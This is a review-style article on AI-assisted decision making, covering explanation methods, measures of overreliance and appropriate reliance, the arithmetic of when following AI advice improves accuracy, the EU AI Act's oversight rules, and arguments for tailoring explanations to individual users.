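# Fitting AI explanations and decision support to the individual user instead of maximising reliance

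## Background: AI advice, explanations and the people who use them

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system gives advice and a person makes the final decision. For example, a clinician reads a suggested treatment before prescribing, or a moderator decides whether to delete a comment that software has flagged. Designers often add an explanation of why the system gave its answer or what supports it, shown with the advice or instead of it. In the standard design, called recommendation-plus-explanation, every user sees the AI's answer and a reason for it on every decision. Researchers have run many experiments on how people use such advice, particularly whether they notice when it is wrong. Another question is whether the explanation, or the help as a whole, should differ between users.

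### One decision in four forms

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a task that makes the designer's options easy to see. With an expert in human movement, they chose the task of prescribing exercise because they wanted something that untrained people could do online but that resembled choosing a medical treatment, where a clinician weighs a patient's condition against preferences, side effects and practical limits.

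A user reads about Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who is obese and gets little exercise. He wants to become more flexible and lose weight, prefers to exercise alone and indoors, and has access to a gym. The user must pick the better of two sets of exercises for him. An expert has already marked one set as better, and the two differ substantially in at least one of intensity, goal, medical condition and safety. For somebody who wants flexibility, the better set might contain pilates and yoga, and the worse one running and rope skipping, which could meet other needs but would not improve flexibility.

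The question can appear in four forms. With no help, the user sees only the description and the two sets. With a recommendation and explanation, the screen also shows which set the AI recommends and a reason, such as that pilates supports flexibility goals. With the explanation only, the user sees the reason but not the recommendation, and has to work out which set to choose. With help on demand, the recommendation and the reason stay hidden until the user clicks for them. The last two forms are meant to make people think about the advice before they accept it. Cognitive forcing designs have the same purpose. They make the user think before or while seeing the advice, for example by asking for a first answer.

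The AI in this task is sometimes wrong by design. In the first round of data collection, it recommended the worse set on three of every twelve questions and gave a true but irrelevant reason. For the person who wants flexibility, it might recommend the set with running, saying that running "maximizes the intensity the person is capable of exerting". A user can catch the mistake only by checking the recommendation against what the person wanted.

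### Kinds of explanation

The researchers crafted those remarks themselves. A working system has to produce explanations automatically, and most experiments use one of a few kinds.

The most studied kind of explanation picks out the features of a case that weighed most in the AI's answer. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's answer to each, and fits a short list of weighted features that reproduces the answers for copies close to the original. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards that prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP, which takes the difference between the model's prediction for this case and its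 average prediction, and divides it among the features. Each feature's share, known in game theory as its Shapley value, is the change in the prediction when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features. For Daniel, either method might produce a bar chart with a long bar for his flexibility goal and a short one for his job. The user of such a chart can see what the model weighed but still has to know which features should count.

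Example-based explanations show other cases. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested a version that shows the user two similar cases from the data the model learned from, with the AI's prediction and the true outcome for each. Someone deciding about Daniel would see two people much like him, and if the AI had got one of them wrong, that would be a warning.

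A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Natalie, a retired woman of 62 who wants both muscle and flexibility. The AI suggests pilates. A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity, its benefits, and that people do it indoors and in groups. In the contrastive explanation, the AI says that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, grants that it may build more muscle, and then discusses only flexibility, where pilates is better. To do this, the system has to predict what the user would have chosen. The study used a model of the average person, so everyone got the same contrast, but the same method could use a separate model of each user.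 Counterfactual explanations, which are similar, describe the smallest change to the case that would have changed the AI's answer. When only two answers are possible, the two kinds of explanation are hard to tell apart.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can explain their answers in fluent prose. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared a raw reasoning trace (the text a model generates before it answers), a summary of such a trace, and a justification that a model writes after the answer is fixed. None of these necessarily describes how the model reached its answer. The researchers also tested a two-sided version with arguments for and against. Explanations can also differ in what they explain. In the fact-checking experiment of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026),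 one explanation relates the evidence to the verdict and another relates it to the model's uncertainty about the verdict.

The tone of an explanation can also be adjusted. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had a language model predict whether students would pass a course and explain each prediction in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. For 55 of the 58 students, the prediction was the same in all three styles. The wording could therefore be made more persuasive without any better grounds for the prediction, which is hard to do with a bar chart of features.

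### Reliance, trust and complementarity

Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which a person's decision follows the AI's advice. Overreliance is following wrong advice, as when the AI recommends running and rope skipping for Daniel's flexibility and the user accepts this. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, as when the AI recommends pilates and yoga but the user picks running. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

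Authors measure this last notion differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two main views, with ten studies behind each. The older one compares only the advice and the final choice, so a user who favoured pilates from the start, and then saw the AI recommend it, counts as relying appropriately. The newer one asks for a first answer before the advice appears and looks only at cases where the two disagree, since otherwise nobody can tell good judgement from coincidence. (A third view, in two studies, asks whether the AI's influence did good or harm.)

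A major hope for AI advice is complementarity, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Suppose an AI answers nine of twelve questions correctly, and a user gets seven right without help. If she follows every recommendation, she scores nine, which is better than her own score but no better than the AI's. To reach ten, she has to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. Chen and colleagues list many experiments in which people with AI support did not achieve complementarity.

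Trust, unlike reliance, is an attitude. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines it as the belief that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Much later work starts from this account. Trust guides reliance, especially when a system is too complex to understand fully, but does not determine it. One user may distrust the exercise software and follow it anyway because she knows nothing about exercise and has nobody else to ask. Another may think highly of the software but overrule its advice for Daniel because the case seems obvious. Raees and Papangelis add that trust is a broad impression of a system while reliance happens case by case, and that people may trust a system simply because it agrees with them. A high trust rating is therefore weak evidence of whether a user would have spotted the bad advice about running.

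For this reason, *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) urges researchers to distinguish measures of attitude from measures of behaviour (XAI is explainable AI, the field that develops explanation methods). Researchers still use the terms loosely. Palod and colleagues, for instance, define "false trust" as the share of wrong answers among those users judged correct, which is closer to overreliance than to an attitude.

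The concepts of overreliance and underreliance also require a right answer. The expert supplied one for Daniel, but many professional decisions have none. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) an AI agent set at random to favour one of two defensible ways to analyse a dataset. In 86% of cases, the practitioners chose the option the agent favoured. None of those choices was overreliance in the usual sense, because neither option was wrong, though it is hard to call that much deference healthy. Ordinary chatbot answers raise a milder form of this problem because they can be partly right or a matter of opinion, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes.

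### How users differ, and how finely support can follow

A user characteristic is anything about a person to which designers could fit the support. Some are stable traits, such as need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Researchers are interested in it because people who score high tend to look for more information and process it more deeply. The usual questionnaire has 18 items. In the study with Daniel, Buçinca and colleagues used the four items most closely tied to the trait and split participants at the median, so "low" there means low relative to that group. The Big Five, psychologists' standard inventory of personality, covers openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) measured all five, along with age and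 gender, which can also be recorded once and kept on file.

Expertise changes slowly, and a user can know the task well without knowing much about AI, or the reverse. A radiologist, for example, may know nothing about machine learning. The exercise study assessed task knowledge with three questions that participants answered without help at the start. Nimmo and colleagues assessed knowledge of AI, less reliably, by asking people to rate their own expertise in AI systems, machine learning and explanations.

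Other characteristics are states that can shift within minutes. A user's trust may drop after the AI makes an obvious mistake. By the twentieth question, she may be putting in less effort and overrelying on the AI, accepting whatever it suggests. A questionnaire at the start can't capture these changes, so a system designed to respond to them has to infer them from behaviour or keep asking.

Tailoring means choosing the explanation or support based on a characteristic of the user. The coarsest way to tailor is by the user's role. Researchers commonly distinguish data scientists, subject-matter experts and ordinary end-users. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that machine-learning practitioners might be able to read a small Bayesian network, a diagram of how variables depend on one another, while laypeople may be more comfortable with a few weighted features.

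Tailoring by individual gives two people in the same role different support. For example, a user who likes to think things through might get only an explanation, while one who does not might get the full recommendation. The case for it depends on a trait-by-support interaction, meaning that different kinds of people do best with different kinds of support.

The most fine-grained form of tailoring is adaptive support, which changes from one decision to the next depending on the user, the case or the AI's uncertainty. Someone might get a full recommendation for Daniel but none on the next question, where the AI is unsure.

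### The dispute

Ribeiro and colleagues argued that people will not use a model they do not trust, and that explanations are important for getting them to trust and use it. In the same year DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme on explainable AI. According to Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, the programme's central objective was users' trust. Early advocates did not want trust to be unconditional. Lundberg and Lee wrote of "appropriate user trust", and Ribeiro and colleagues wanted doctors to be able to reject a bad prediction. Critics make two objections. One is that trust and uptake are the wrong target, because people who follow more advice may also follow more bad advice. The other is that one design cannot suit everyone, which is how Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, presents the case for adaptive support. Many critics hold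 both views, but neither implies the other. A designer could aim for appropriate reliance while giving everyone the same improved explanation, or could tailor explanations to each person to maximise compliance. Sceptics such as Nimmo and colleagues doubt that traits like personality affect how people use explanations enough to make tailoring to them worthwhile.

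## Theory: when more reliance improves decisions and when it harms them

When a decision has only two options, simple arithmetic shows whether a person would make better decisions by following more of the AI's advice. The answer depends on how good the AI is and how well that person can tell good advice from bad.

### The accuracy formula

Suppose a user works through a series of cases like Daniel's, each with two sets of exercises to choose between. The AI recommends the better set in a share a of the cases. The user follows correct advice at a rate f_c and wrong advice at a rate f_w. She can reach the right answer by following correct advice, which happens in a·f_c of all cases, or by overriding wrong advice, which happens in (1 − a)(1 − f_w) of them. (With only two options, anyone who overrides wrong advice ends up with the right answer.) Her accuracy is the sum:

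accuracy = a·f_c + (1 − a)(1 − f_w)

The AI alone would be right in a share a of the cases. Subtracting a from her accuracy shows that she beats the AI only if

(1 − a)(1 − f_w) > a(1 − f_c)

On the left are her good overrides, which correct the AI's mistakes, and on the right her bad overrides, which reject correct advice.

Suppose an AI gives advice on 21 cases and is correct in 15 of them, a score of 71.4%. User A follows 90% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong advice. On average she gets 16.5 cases right, or 78.6%, which is better than the AI alone. User B cannot tell correct advice from wrong, follows 60% of each, and scores 54.3% on average. The designer then makes the explanations more persuasive, and both users follow more advice.

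| | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 90% | 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 78.6% |
| User A, pushed to follow more | 95% | 75% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 75.0% |
| User B | 60% | 60% | 2.4 | 6 | 54.3% |
| User B, pushed to follow more | 90% | 90% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 67.1% |

The same push makes A worse and B better because their overrides differed in quality. Two out of three of A's overrides were right, so halving their number lost her more correct answers than it gained. B rejected advice at random from an AI that is usually right, so most of her overrides were mistakes and she gained by making fewer of them. In general, a push helps when a times the rise in f_c is larger than (1 − a) times the rise in f_w. With this AI, a 25-point rise in following wrong advice has to come with a rise of more than 10 points in following correct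 advice, and A's rise was only five points.

The right change therefore depends on the user. A should follow wrong advice less often, while B should follow all advice more often unless somebody can teach her to recognise mistakes. A log of how often people follow the advice would not show this difference, since after the push A follows 89% of it and B 90%. Average accuracy would hide it too. If half the users are like A and half like B, the push raises the average from 66.4% to 71.1%, and an experimenter who looked only at that figure would call the new explanations a success.

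Real people are less consistent than A and B. *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data on forensic decisions and found that the reasoning behind overreliance may vary from case to case rather than being a stable tendency. The same person could resemble A on familiar cases and B on unfamiliar ones.

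### Measuring appropriate reliance

The simplest measures count how often people go along with the AI. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the AI's advice. Their switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right, so after the push, A and B would have almost the same agreement fraction.

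*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers report final accuracy together with adherence, the share of advice that a person follows. A given level of adherence allows a range of accuracies. If an AI is right in seven of ten cases and a person follows it in seven, she scores 100% if her three overrides all correct mistakes and 40% if they all reject correct advice. The paper measures the quality of reliance by where her accuracy falls in this range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

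The analysis also shows that a person must follow more than a fraction 2a − 1 of the AI's advice to outperform it. This minimum is 43% for the AI in the example and 80% for an AI that is right nine times in ten. Someone who overrides more than a fifth of the second AI's advice will reject more correct recommendations than there are mistakes to catch.

Two designs can also produce the same accuracy, one by reducing reliance and the other by increasing it. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who cannot tell good advice from bad, follow half the recommendations of an AI that is right 70% of the time, and score 50%. An explanation that reduces their adherence to 30% could raise their score to 60% if they now follow only correct advice. An explanation that increases adherence to 90% could also raise it to 60%, even if every recommendation they reject is correct. Luck can also affect results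 in small experiments. Someone who follows seven of ten recommendations at random has an 18% chance of outscoring an AI that is right on seven.

Adherence and accuracy do not show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of this. They are the basis of the newer view that Raees and Papangelis describe, in which users answer once before seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance measures how often users switched when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often users kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

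A user might get 14 of 21 cases right before she sees any advice. The advice is correct in 15 cases. She starts wrong in five of these and switches to the correct answer in four, so her relative AI reliance is 80%. The advice is wrong in the other six. She starts right in four of these and keeps her answer in three, so her relative self-reliance is 75%. She ends up following wrong advice in three cases, but in two of them she had already chosen the wrong answer. The older definition counts all three as overreliance, while Schemmer's counts only the case where she gave up a correct answer.

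Researchers have good reason to report separately how often people switch to correct advice and how often they keep their own correct answers. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included example cases were better at switching to correct advice than people who saw only feature-based explanations. But they were worse at keeping their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

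*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* reports that some researchers add together the cases where people follow correct advice and the cases where they override wrong advice. This total can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they affected people's willingness to follow correct and incorrect advice about equally, and people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The higher total is therefore not evidence that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

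All these measures judge decisions in hindsight. If an AI is right nine times out of ten on some kind of case, a user with nothing else to go on should follow it, but the usual definition counts following it in the tenth case as overreliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposed judging the strategy instead of the outcome, so that reliance is appropriate if the AI can be expected to do better than the person. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a formal definition.

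They were responding to a contradiction in the literature. When people with AI support score below the AI alone, they would have done better by always following it, which suggests underreliance. But when researchers count the errors in such experiments, they often find that most consist of accepting wrong advice, which is overreliance. User B after the push, for example, would gain by following every recommendation, yet she has accepted 5.4 wrong ones and rejected only 1.5 correct ones.

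Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare this with the level of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and knows how likely each answer is to be right. Suppose a physiotherapist and the AI disagree on ten cases. Four involve an injury, and she is right in three of those. The AI is right in five of the other six. An ideal decision-maker would side with her on the injuries and with the AI on the rest, and the eight cases this gets right are the benchmark. The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always ignoring it. Here, always following it is better and gets six right. The gap of two cases is the most that combining their judgements can add.

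The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in six of the ten disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 60%. If the physiotherapist also follows it in six but picks them at random, her reliance level is appropriate, but she gets only 5.2 cases right on average, fewer than if she had always followed the AI. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall discrimination loss, because she fails to distinguish the cases where the AI is better. If she follows the AI in all ten, the shortfall is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too much or too little overall. Even the ideal decision-maker gets two cases wrong, but nobody could have known which two, and this definition counts them as neither overreliance nor underreliance.

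The distinction changes how one reads earlier results. Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on questions from a law-school admission test, and suspected that explanations had failed to help because people overrelied on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the shortfall was discrimination loss. Making people more or less trusting overall would hardly have helped, but showing them where the AI tends to fail might have. The main calculation sets the benchmark too high because it treats the outcomes in the data as if the ideal decision-maker could have known them, though Guo and colleagues report that a more conservative version led to the same conclusions.

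These frameworks can classify the same person differently. By the usual definition, User B both overrelies and underrelies at the start, since she accepts 3.6 wrong recommendations and rejects six correct ones. Schoeffer and colleagues compare adherence with the AI's accuracy, so they would say she underrelies at 60% adherence and overrelies at 90%, although her decisions are more accurate at 90%. Guo and colleagues could not classify her without knowing her first answers.

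Researchers disagree about whether to ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. Schemmer's measures and Guo's framework both depend on this first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used this kind of design. Schoeffer and colleagues object that in many workplaces people see the case and the advice together, and that a first answer can anchor the final one. There is some evidence that asking for a first answer changes behaviour. In Fogliato and colleagues' (2021) experiment on predicting re-arrest, Guo and colleagues found less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss among people who answered first.

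Thirteen of the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed report overreliance separately and only eight report underreliance, so this literature is better at detecting harm to users like A than losses among users like B.

### The case against maximising reliance

According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI in decision making, earlier research focused on maximising how much people follow advice. Critics have made several arguments against this aim, some stronger than others.

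People who follow more advice also follow more of the AI's errors, but this does not prove that their accuracy falls, as User B shows. Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that improving the AI's accuracy alone could make overreliance worse, because people neglect base rates and take the system's general reliability for the probability that it is right in a particular case. Suppose a system flags 90% of forged signatures and 10% of genuine ones, and 5% of signatures are forged. A flagged signature then has only a 32% chance of being a forgery, but someone who thinks of the system as 90% reliable may accept the flag without checking it.

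A second worry is that users may lose skill. The formula covers a single session and treats the rates as fixed. If people who accept most advice get less practice at judging cases, someone like A could slowly become someone like B, and maximising reliance would produce the users for whom high reliance is best. Raees and Papangelis found that reliance experiments rarely measure loss of skill, so evidence of this change over time has to come from experiments on learning and studies of professionals.

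The argument from responsibility would apply even if the user never improved on the AI's accuracy. An organisation that holds a person responsible for a decision assumes that she could have decided otherwise. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act contains a version of this idea. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and decide "in any particular situation" to disregard, override or reverse that output. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

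These requirements do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were not ready.

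Article 14 does not prohibit high reliance. An overseer who considers every recommendation and accepts them all has done nothing wrong. The law protects her ability to disagree, but a designer can weaken that ability without removing it. For example, an interface built to maximise agreement could keep its override button and make people very unlikely to press it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the companies that provide AI systems, that this duty will be hard to enforce, and that the Act does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

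Designers who want reliance often measure it with a questionnaire, but self-ratings are a poor guide to how much people actually rely on an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of their own reliance correlated only moderately (0.43) with how often they followed the AI's advice, and accounted for 18% of the variation. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to give lower ratings. A company that chose the version of its product with the highest ratings might therefore choose the one whose users check the AI least.

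### When the AI is much better than the user

A defender of high reliance can reply with the same formula. If a user cannot tell good advice from bad, f_c and f_w are equal. Call both of them f, and her accuracy becomes

accuracy = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)f

The user's expected accuracy rises with f, the share of the AI's advice she follows, whenever the AI does better than chance, and it is highest when she follows all of it. If the AI is right 90% of the time, following ten percentage points more of its advice raises her expected accuracy by eight points. Schoeffer and colleagues accepted this in an earlier version of their work, *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023), writing that even "blindly" following more advice raises expected accuracy.

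As AI systems improve, even a user with reasonable judgement can start to make decisions worse by overriding them. Suppose a user follows 90% of correct advice and catches 60% of the AI's mistakes. With the AI from the example, she raises accuracy from 71.4% to 81.4%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, she lowers accuracy to 88.5%. Even if she caught every mistake, accuracy would reach only 90.5%, because she would still reject 10% of the correct advice.

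In some experiments, people could have followed all of the AI's advice and lost little accuracy, or even gained some. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) in which the AI was right in 67.4% of cases. People who saw static explanations followed 85.9% of its advice and were right in 61.5% of cases. They rejected correct advice in 10.0% of all cases and caught mistakes in only 4.1%, so following all of the advice would have raised their accuracy by about six points. In an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Guo and colleagues found that the AI was so consistently better than people at this task that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers.

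The reply's arithmetic is sound, but it does not justify a general policy of maximising reliance. It justifies more reliance only as a means to accuracy, so anyone who uses it has to show that the users in question cannot spot the AI's errors and that the AI is usually right on the cases they will face. An AI that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only 40% of the time on some unusual group of patients, and a user who cannot tell its good recommendations from its bad ones becomes less accurate on that group with every additional recommendation she follows. Pushing all users to rely more on the AI will also remove the good overrides of users like A.

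Persuasive explanations are also not clearly the best way to improve decisions. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people did better when the screen stated the AI's accuracy than when it highlighted the words behind the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues attributed the improvement to lower discrimination loss.

If the best policy is to follow every AI recommendation, the person adds nothing to accuracy, which is an argument for automating the decision. Fok and Weld raise the question of whether an AI with superhuman performance should simply operate alone. An organisation may still keep a person in the process to take responsibility for decisions, but a design that leads her to agree every time defeats that purpose.

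Accuracy also counts all errors equally, though they are seldom equally bad. If accepting wrong advice is c times as bad as rejecting correct advice, overriding the AI is better once the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1/(1 + c). This threshold is one half when both errors are equally bad, but one fifth if accepting a dangerous exercise plan is four times as bad as rejecting a good one. The AI in the example is wrong in 29% of cases, so at the lower threshold even User B's random overrides would be worthwhile, and pushing her to follow more advice would do harm.

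## Theory: the arguments for fitting explanations to the person, and what they require

Users A and B needed opposite changes, and one explanation is unlikely to produce both. Advocates of tailoring also have more general reasons to expect a single design to fail, based on what an explanation is, the different jobs people do with an AI system, and how people think and learn. Their arguments establish that people differ in ways that matter to an explanation, but designers should not always respond by giving people different explanations.

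### Explaining something to somebody

The philosopher Carl Hempel's 1948 theory treats an explanation as an argument, with general laws and particular facts as the premises and the event as the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* gives an example: an infant's cells have three copies of chromosome 21, and every infant with three copies has Down's syndrome, so this infant has it. On Hempel's view, this is an explanation no matter who hears it, and philosophers cannot settle whether it is useful to a particular person. But useless arguments can have the same form. For example, no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and Butch is a man who takes them, so Butch has not become pregnant.

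Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1980 that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Such a question asks why one thing happened rather than certain alternatives, and it calls for a certain kind of reason, such as a cause. People often leave the alternatives unspoken, so two people can ask different questions in the same words. For example, two users might ask why the AI recommends pilates for Daniel. If one wants to know why it didn't recommend running, "it improves flexibility" answers her question. That doesn't help the other user, who wonders why it didn't recommend gymnastics, because gymnastics also improves flexibility. He needs to know that gymnastics may be too hard on the joints of a man of Daniel's weight.

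Achinstein (1985), in *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, also argued for a "pragmatic" account, in which context matters. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) applies the idea to AI. Under a pragmatic theory, an explanation must be a good answer for this explainer to give this audience, whereas under a non-pragmatic theory it need only be the correct answer to a question. A correct chart that its readers cannot understand therefore fails under a pragmatic theory.

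Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that, unless van Fraassen restricts which reasons count as relevant, almost anything could explain almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* separates two claims. One is that people want different things explained, which is uncontroversial and which Hempel could have accepted. The other, which is disputed, is that people's interests still determine whether an answer explains even after the question has been completely specified. Tailoring requires only that users ask different questions or start from different knowledge, so it does not depend on the disputed claim.

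Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, thinks van Fraassen's and Achinstein's theories lack any objectivity, but he too concludes that one strategy will not suit everyone. An explanation in the traditional sense must be true, and he argues that nobody can give a true causal account of most individual decisions by a deep neural network. People can still understand such a system through a simplified model, much as scientists learn from idealisations that are literally false. Which simplification works depends on what its users know and want. A novice scientist can expect to master the best explanations in her field one day, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to understand the software as well as a computer scientist does.

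Psychologists have found that people fit their explanations to their listeners without being asked. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews this research and describes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues. Participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. Some partners already knew about George, some knew about the circumstances of the fight, and some knew neither. Participants chose causes that they thought their partner did not know. Miller also describes Halpern and Pearl's formal version of the idea, in which a listener considers several situations possible and an explanation is a fact that rules out enough of them to identify the cause. A fact the listener already knew doesn't rule out any of these situations, so it doesn't explain the event to her, though it may explain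 it to somebody else.

Finding what a listener knows can take longer than the listener is willing to wait. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model an explainer who tries one concept after another until she reaches one that the listener shares and can build on. If the explainer has N concepts and the listener shares K of them, the expected number of attempts is

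N / (K + 1)

With 100 concepts, a listener who shares 19 of them needs five attempts on average, and one who shares four needs 20. Truong and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to understand a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. An engineer who starts with the mathematics may run out of time, while one who starts by comparing the trees to second opinions may succeed at once. An explainer who knew in advance what the doctor knows could skip the search. The calculation otherwise makes explaining easier than it is in practice, since it assumes that every concept connects to every other and that the listener accepts any valid chain of reasoning.

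These arguments make a good case for fitting explanations to people's questions and knowledge, but give no reason to fit them to personality. Nor does the system have to guess what users want to know, because a user who wonders "why not gymnastics?" can ask. Miller cites EDGE, a system Alison Cawsey built decades ago. It estimated the user's knowledge and level of expertise and updated both estimates during a dialogue, partly by asking questions, but its evaluation was anecdotal.

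The evidence also concerns how people explain things and which explanations they like, not whether explanations help listeners make better decisions. Miller suggests that simpler explanations may build more trust than more probable ones, because people are more likely to understand and accept them. An explanation that fits the listener perfectly could make her more likely to follow the AI's advice even when that advice is wrong.

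### Developers, professionals and the people affected

People can need different explanations of the same AI system because they have different roles. Richard Tomsett and colleagues distinguished six roles in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018). In a bank that uses AI to assess loans, creators build the system, operators enter the data and read the output, and executors use the output to decide on the loan. Decision-subjects are the applicants, data-subjects are the people whose records the creators used to train the system, and examiners audit it. A creator may want to see which features cause errors. An applicant may want to know what she could change before applying again, and a list of the model's internal weights would not tell her.

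Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) make a recent version of this argument in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*. They imagine a system that recommends changing a drug dose and shows scores of +0.12 for the patient's age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. These scores help a developer who wants to know how the algorithm decided, but a practitioner wants to know why the recommendation makes sense, and needs reasons that draw on medical knowledge, the patient's situation and the usual care protocols. Meske and colleagues propose that language models write such explanations. They base their design principles on earlier theory, interviews with and observations of six nursing staff in German home care, and interviews with six AI experts.

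That work can show what people feel they lack, but it does not test whether they would decide better if they had it. A fluent medical rationale could also make a wrong dose sound reasonable. Meske and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by asking how designers can keep explanations faithful and who is responsible when an explanation is easy to understand but imperfect.

The role argument is persuasive for fitting explanations to whole groups, but it gives little reason to vary them within a group such as the people who make the final decisions. For example, two nurses who must check the same dose have the same task and could use the same explanation.

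In *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), Harini Suresh and colleagues thought that roles were too crude a way to describe users. A role combines what someone knows with what she is trying to do, and they proposed describing the two separately. Knowledge may be formal, practical or personal, and it may concern machine learning, the subject area or the wider setting. A nurse who once worked as a programmer could then get a different explanation than other nurses do, because of what she knows.

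### Knowledge and willingness to think hard

Research on learning gives better evidence that people in the same role can need different support. Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues found that electrical trainees with little experience learned more from wiring diagrams with built-in explanatory text, while more experienced trainees did better with the diagram alone. This is called the expertise reversal effect, in which help that benefits beginners becomes useless or harmful as they learn.

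The usual account is that working memory can hold only a few things at once. A beginner needs the knowledge in the text to make sense of the diagram. An experienced trainee already has that knowledge in long-term memory, so if she reads the text anyway, she has to match it against what she knows, which takes attention away from the circuit. By analogy, a physiotherapist who reads that pilates supports flexibility learns nothing and loses time she could have spent on Daniel's medical condition.

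Extra detail can also distort judgement. Miller describes experiments in which Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades. Adding irrelevant facts about the student lowered the predictions when he studied 31 hours a week and raised them when he studied three. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared when people learned that the facts were picked at random, which suggests that people normally assume whatever they are told is relevant. A chart of ten features could likewise weaken the influence of the two that matter. But facts that are irrelevant to everyone can be cut for everyone, so tailoring is useful only for facts that some users need and others already know.

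People also differ in how much effort they are willing to make. Somebody with a low need for cognition may skip a long explanation and accept the recommendation, while a short explanation may frustrate somebody with a high need for cognition. Conati, Verbert and colleagues argue in *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization* that cognitive abilities and personality affect when explanations help, even among people doing the same task. They report a few cases where explanations helped one kind of student and hindered another.

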